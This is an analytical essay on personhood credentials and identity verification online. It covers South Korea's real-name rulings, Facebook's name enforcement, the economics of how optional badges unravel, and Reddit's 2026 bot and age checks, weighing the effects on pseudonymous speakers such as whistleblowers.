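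The court defined anonymous expression as speech in which the speaker discloses her identity to nobody, so posting under a nickname did not count if her identity was on record. An account code comes much closer to that standard and would remove most of the third objection. The first objection would remain, because a government would still have to explain why taking down posts and tracing offenders was not enough.

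Open Net's *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (2023) reports that investigators obtained the identity data behind millions of web pages every year, without a warrant and without telling the writers. Its author testified as an expert in the case, and Open Net is a digital-rights group that grew out of the litigation, so it is hardly neutral. *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* (2012) calls the policy a partial success that kept public support.

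South Korea kept some identity checks. In December 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold them for message boards run by public institutions (Choi Seok-jin, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*). The complainant had wanted to post on the board of the National Human Rights Commission, according to CYRILLA's *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022). A Korean civil servant would have to identify herself to post a complaint about her own ministry on its official board.

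### Names that looked false to Facebook

A company can also shut people out with its own name rule, which it enforces by deciding which names are real. *Real Names and Responsible Speech* quotes Richard Allan, Facebook's policy chief for Europe, defending the company's rule by saying that "the creation of fake accounts threatens the integrity of our whole system".

In September 2014 Facebook locked the accounts of several hundred drag performers and others who used stage names, many of them in San Francisco. One user had reported them all as fake. Facebook's product chief, Chris Cox, apologised that October and said the rule had never required legal names, only the names people used in everyday life. Native American users had similar trouble because their surnames looked invented to reviewers. Dana Lone Hill, a Lakota writer, lost access in early 2015 and had to send identification to get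 it back.

Facebook kept its rule on names, but in December 2015 it began testing a new way of enforcing it. Anyone who reported a name had to give more detail, and people asked to confirm their names could explain special circumstances, such as being transgender or having escaped an abuser. This made malicious reports more work, but people still had to tell Facebook facts that many of them wanted to keep private.

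EFF disputes Facebook's claim that authentic names keep users safe. It cites a report by Disqus, which runs comment sections for other sites, that people are kindest when they use pseudonyms. A personhood credential contains no name for a reviewer to doubt, so it would have spared the drag performers. But under a one-account rule, each performer would have had to choose between a stage account and a private one.

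### Whether people believe the promise

An anonymous credential protects speech only if people trust it enough to speak. For a user study also titled *Personhood Credentials*, Ide, Sharma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people, mostly in the United States and Europe, in October 2024. They showed each person a short video about the idea, then discussed how it might work for banks, hospitals, social media and other services.

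After the video, everyone could say what such a credential was for, but some still had doubts about it. One woman had heard that World scans people's irises and checks them again later, and she reasoned that it must keep some data. "I don't exactly know how much privacy I have in human tests," she said, and she preferred email because she knew what the company stored. Her suspicion was reasonable, since outside operators do hold the iris code, split into pieces. Another participant worried that the few institutions issuing credentials could abuse their power.

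Others saw benefits. A woman who earned money from online surveys thought bots were taking her places, and a gamer wanted them out of his matches. Neither was thinking about saying something dangerous, which is when doubt about the privacy promise would matter most.

The group was small but unusually well placed to judge, since 87% had a degree and 65% had a background in technology. If they were unsure, most forum users would probably find it even harder to tell a private check from an intrusive one. However, the scenarios were hypothetical and nobody in the study had to verify before posting, so it doesn't show how many would have stayed silent. A forum could find out by requiring the check of a random half of its new members, then comparing how many in each half post and what they post about.

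### People who cannot enrol

Some people are willing to enrol but cannot. The Korean system mostly relied on resident registration numbers, so foreigners and overseas Koreans who had none could not post on the covered sites. The court said that this wholly denied them freedom of expression. A credential based on the same numbers would shut out the same people, even if it kept its users anonymous.

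About 850 million people worldwide have no official identification, according to the World Bank, a more recent estimate than the 1.1 billion in the 2020 review of vouching schemes. Roughly half of them are children, and many of the adults are not online, so only some of the 850 million would lose a forum they now use. Many other people have identification that a phone cannot read. For example, an American with a driving licence but no passport book cannot get Nescio ID's label on Bluesky.

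A refugee may have left home without papers, and replacing a passport ordinarily means asking the consulate of the government she fled. Iris scans and vouching do not require a passport, but they may not work for her either. In a review of existing systems, Ide and colleagues found BrightID users complaining that they could not find enough people to connect with, or could not recover an account because they had not set up recovery contacts in time.

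Nearly all the designs also assume that each person has their own phone. In a family that shares one, a father can use his daughter's credential and check which sites she has joined. Official systems have hardware problems too. Ide and colleagues note that Estonia's digital identity depends on smart-card equipment, and that India's biometric registration can be difficult for rural people.

A forum can silence or shut out fewer people by accepting several kinds of proof, though this would let some people open extra accounts. It could also let unverified people post under tighter limits, as long as readers do not come to treat a missing verification badge as a sign of a bot.

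Governments can also take identification away from people who had it. In February 2023 Nicaragua stripped more than 300 of its opponents of their nationality, among them the novelist Sergio Ramírez. An issuer that relied on Nicaraguan citizenship would have had to refuse them. Credentials issued earlier might have kept working until they expired, which would have happened sooner if the issuer used short expiry dates to discourage people from selling them. Opponents who had found refuge abroad could have enrolled again with their new country's issuer, if the forum accepted it, but those still in Nicaragua would not have had that option.

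## Whether checks stay optional

People who cannot enrol, or would rather not, lose nothing if a check stays optional. Most supporters of personhood credentials propose this kind of check, a signal that speakers can choose to add to an account. Critics expect it to become a condition of being heard, even if no law or forum ever requires it.

### How a voluntary badge unravels

The critics' argument comes from economics. Grossman and Milgrom published versions of it in 1981, according to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026). Peppet's *Unraveling Privacy* (2011) illustrates it with a sealed crate that holds up to 100 oranges. The seller may stay silent but may not lie about the number. A seller with 100 will say so to get the full price. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 also speaks up, and the same reasoning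 applies in turn to each seller down to the one with a single orange.

Peppet, a law professor, saw that the same could happen with personal information once people could easily prove things about themselves. If careful drivers let insurers monitor their cars for a discount, refusing starts to look like an admission of bad driving. He quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

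Suppose a forum has 100 accounts, 80 run by people and 20 by machines that cannot pass the check. An unverified account loses a share of its audience equal to the chance that it is a machine. Of the 80 people, 45 will verify if staying unverified would lose them more than 15% of their audience. Another 15 will verify if the loss would pass 30%, and 15 more if it would pass 45%. The last five, including the civil servant, would rather lose 90% than verify.

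| People verified | People unverified | Machines unverified | Chance that an unverified account is a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 45 | 35 | 20 | 36% |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% |

Each group that verifies pushes the figure past the next group's limit, though nobody is forced to verify. By the end, readers can reasonably guess that the civil servant is a bot. The silent orange seller really does have fewer oranges, but the civil servant is as human as the people with badges. She hasn't verified because she is afraid to, and readers cannot see that.

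*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) examines the same problem for managers who decide what to tell investors. All managers can still end up disclosing unless some would lose more by disclosing than by being taken for the worst case. On the forum, the people with the most to fear are in that position.

### What slows it down

The result depends heavily on how common machines are. If 4 of the 100 accounts were machines, close to Meta's estimate of false accounts among its own users, the penalty for not verifying would start at 4%, too low for anyone in the example to verify. Even if 75 people verified for other reasons, only 16% of the remaining 25 accounts would be machines.

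Readers may also be less suspicious than the theory assumes. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran laboratory games in which one player could share information with another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and hid bad news, as expected, but many receivers were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Forum readers rarely find out whether an account they trusted was a machine, so they may learn slowly.

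Other evidence suggests that people do react to a missing label. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that participants relied on the presence or absence of a label when they judged whether news posts were true. The parallel is loose because those labels marked content made by AI, not by people. *Before you start following and posting on Bluesky* (Ohi, 2026), a user's guide to that network, includes a cartoon of someone who sees an empty profile, wonders whether the account is a bot and decides not to follow back yet.

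Readers can also infer less from an unverified account when they know that many people have no way to verify. An American's account without Nescio ID's label, for example, may belong to someone with no passport book. A credential that everyone can get, such as a free state wallet, shuts out fewer people, but readers then won't think of an innocent explanation for those who still don't verify.

### Rules that could stop it

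Peppet compares three kinds of legal rule. A ban on asking for information usually fails because the people who benefit from revealing it volunteer it anyway, as job applicants do on their CVs. A ban on disclosing it can work for banks, which are not allowed to publicise their inspection reports, but would be hard to justify for individuals. He thinks a ban on using the information works best. In the United States, a 2008 law stops health insurers from using genetic test results, so a healthy applicant gains nothing by showing one.

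A forum can apply the rule against use by giving verified and unverified posts equal reach in its ranking software. It can apply a mild version of the rule against telling by leaving out the public badge, so that readers cannot discount an account for lacking one. The forum could still use credentials to count votes. Both rules depend on the forum keeping to them under pressure from verified members, who would gain from a badge. Peppet expects the same conflict between consumers, with educated and affluent people among those who want to disclose.

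Accepting several kinds of proof lets some holdouts verify with an issuer they trust. It also guards against the danger Buterin identified, that services can demand any proof that nearly everyone holds. But it doesn't stop the unravelling, because the remaining holdouts look more suspicious as more people verify.

Norms can also help keep checks optional. When more than 700 American colleges made admission test scores optional, applicants with the best scores sent them. But a study of about 3,000 applicants found that Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold scores, even reasonably good ones. The study suggests they may have shared a view that the test was unfair. A community that admires pseudonymous writers might likewise refuse to treat a missing badge as a bad sign. Peppet doubts that norms survive where the information is worth money.

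### Badges and reach

Existing platform badges mostly show who somebody is. Bluesky (2025) introduced a blue check for accounts that are "authentic and notable", and lets selected organisations verify accounts too. By then, more than 270,000 accounts had used a web domain they control as their username. One volunteer group, described in atproto.nl's *Geverifieerd worden*, verifies members of the Dutch community free of charge and sets no minimum number of followers. It is one of many verifiers, much as supporters of plural identity would like. But it looks for profile details such as a home city or workplace, which a pseudonymous writer has to leave out.

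Nescio ID's label requires no such clues, and only people who subscribe to the label can see it, so most readers don't notice who lacks one.

*Tiered Anonymity on Social-Media Platforms as a Countermeasure against Deepfakes* (2025) reports that Meta, X and YouTube tie reach, visibility or income to voluntary identity disclosure or a minimum level of engagement. The paper supports this approach and proposes letting ordinary users stay pseudonymous while requiring verification from accounts whose reach passes a threshold. Under that rule, the civil servant would lose her protection just as her posts began to reach a large audience. The paper does not measure how much reach a badge adds. X's check is also mainly a paid subscription, so a boost for its holders would be weak evidence of the effect of proof of personhood. No published experiment appears to have given personhood badges to randomly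 chosen accounts and compared their audiences, though a platform could do this in a few weeks.

Meta began offering a free "Facebook Verified" badge in September 2026. In *Meta's new "Facebook Verified" badge*, written for the British campaign group Clean Up the Internet, Babbs and Stewardson (2026) take the badge as proof that users want verification and that platforms can afford to offer it free. They also think the badge falls short, and want the regulator Ofcom to decide how robust a scheme must be to count under the Online Safety Act. The Act's filter against unverified users, which worried the Wikimedia Foundation, is the opposite of equal reach. If 30% of readers switched it on, an unverified writer would lose 30% of her possible audience, whatever those readers thought of her.

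### Reddit since March

In March 2026 Huffman said that Reddit would ask accounts to prove they were human only in "rare" cases, when they seemed "fishy", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. An account that fails may face restrictions. Reddit was already removing about 100,000 accounts a day, but AI had made it harder to tell people from programs. Reddit also had a commercial reason to act, since advertisers and the AI companies that license its posts are paying for human conversation, as PPC Land points out in *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026).

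Reddit prefers passkeys, then outside biometric services such as World ID, then government ID. One person can use a passkey for many accounts, however. Huffman promised that no system would reveal a user's identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to the checking company, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). He acknowledged a grey area around moderators who post by hand but use scripts for routine work, because the software might label them as apps. Reddit allows people to post AI-written text.

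Many users welcomed labels for bots but objected to the checks, fearing that Reddit would wrongly flag real people. One woman said Instagram had mistaken her account for a bot and closed it, and had not restored it after she sent videos of herself. Others noted that Reddit would treat users' complaints as evidence, so opponents could report people with minority views until Reddit made them prove they were human. Huffman's post described no safeguard against this.

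In October Huffman announced a further change, that people would need to log in to read most of Reddit. Tests were due to begin outside the United States. This time he wanted to stop companies from copying Reddit's data and to sell more relevant advertising, according to Slashdot's *Reddit Will Force Everyone to Log In* (2026). He said that Reddit did not need to know who its users were: "Honestly, we don't want to know." About 59% of daily visitors were logged out in the third quarter, according to Oberoi's *Reddit is coming for logged-out browsing, and users aren't having it* (2026).

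On 7 December Reddit extended age checks worldwide. Sanders (2026) explains in *Reddit users fume at new age verification enforcement* that software first predicts each user's age from how long the account and its email address have existed, and if necessary from posts, comments and subscriptions. Users whose age it cannot predict must confirm it through Apple's or Google's app store, or send a selfie or ID to Persona, a verification company. Reddit expects most people to notice no change, though users with 15-year-old accounts reported being asked to confirm their age.

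Reddit's method is hardest on new pseudonymous accounts. A careful whistleblower opens a new account with a new email address, so she lacks the older account and older email address that would let her skip the check. If Reddit classes her as a teenager, she can no longer receive chat requests, which a reporter might have used to reach her. The restrictions Sanders lists do not stop her from posting.

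Reddit's check for bots is still selective, so this is not unravelling. The company chose each change, partly under pressure from governments. But the changes support one another. Reddit said the wider age checks would help it move to a logged-in service (Bell, 2026, *Reddit is expanding age verification and working on parental controls*). One user who disliked the checks told Sanders' readers that mandatory age checks were among the few sure ways to kill bot farms.

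### Age laws as a way in

A law about children can lead to checks on everyone, because a site has to tell adults from minors before it can restrict minors. Reddit attributes its ID checks in Britain and Australia to such laws, and in March it expected to need the checks in some American states too, according to Slashdot.

| Place | What the site or its checker collects | Can an adult still open an unlinked political account? |
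|---|---|---|
| Britain | A selfie or ID for mature material | Yes, for now; a ban on social media for under-16s starts in May 2027 |
| Australia | An age estimate for account holders, with ID as one option | Yes, if the estimate puts her over 16; otherwise she must supply more |
| US states | Often a face photo, an ID and the site visited | It depends on the state and on whether its law covers the site |
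| EU | With the age app, proof of being over a set age | Yes, if the site accepts the app and the app hides who she is |

In Britain, Persona keeps uploads for up to seven days and does not see what users do on Reddit, according to FIDO Alliance's *Reddit implements mandatory ID verification for UK users under Online Safety Act*. Reddit keeps only the result and the user's date of birth, which would be stored with the pseudonym. If the 500 employees of a ministry are spread evenly over 45 years of age, there are more than 16,000 possible birth dates, and about 97% of the employees share theirs with no colleague. A subpoena for the date of birth alone would therefore probably identify a civil servant who posts under a pseudonym.

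American state laws differ in what they cover. The Texas law that the Supreme Court upheld covers only sites with a large share of sexual material, but the Louisiana and Georgia laws cover every user of a social network, so they directly affect political speech.

The EU's app comes closest to an anonymous check. Porcelli explains that a provider checks a person once and gives the app a batch of age proofs, which websites can verify without registering. In April 2026 the European Commission urged member states to make the app available by the end of the year. The provider sees every proof it issues, so it could recognise one that a site sent back, unless the app uses a zero-knowledge proof instead. Zero-knowledge proofs are the specification's preferred method, but EFF noted that the released app did not yet offer them. The app establishes only age and does not stop one adult from verifying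 fifty accounts, so a forum that wanted to count people would need an additional check.

### Could a good check prevent a worse one?

Supporters, including Adler and colleagues in 2024, reply that checks are coming anyway, so the useful question is which kind. Age laws have strengthened this argument. It also has a little support from German politics, where the Social Democrats answered Merz's demand for real names with the EU wallet.

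Reddit's record suggests otherwise. In March Huffman praised tools that keep identity separate from account data, but the fallback in December was a selfie or an ID. He could fairly say that a passkey does not prove age, but private proofs of age exist. Nescio ID's label, for example, already shows that its holder is 18 or older without revealing a birth date.

Better evidence would be a large platform that stopped accepting selfies and ID uploads once a private proof became available, or a parliament that dropped a real-name bill because such a proof existed. The EU app allows a comparison during 2027. The argument gains real support if sites ask for fewer documents in countries that offer the app than they do elsewhere, and loses some if sites offer the app alongside uploads and most people choose to upload.

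A private check can also speed up the unravelling it is supposed to make harmless. In the forum with 4 machines among 100 accounts, nobody bothered to verify. If a new credential is so easy and private that 75 people will use it to avoid losing even 3% of their audience, all 75 verify, and the chance that an unverified account is a machine rises from 4% to 16%. The civil servant is better off only if she trusts the credential enough to use it too. If she doesn't, she loses four times as many readers as before.
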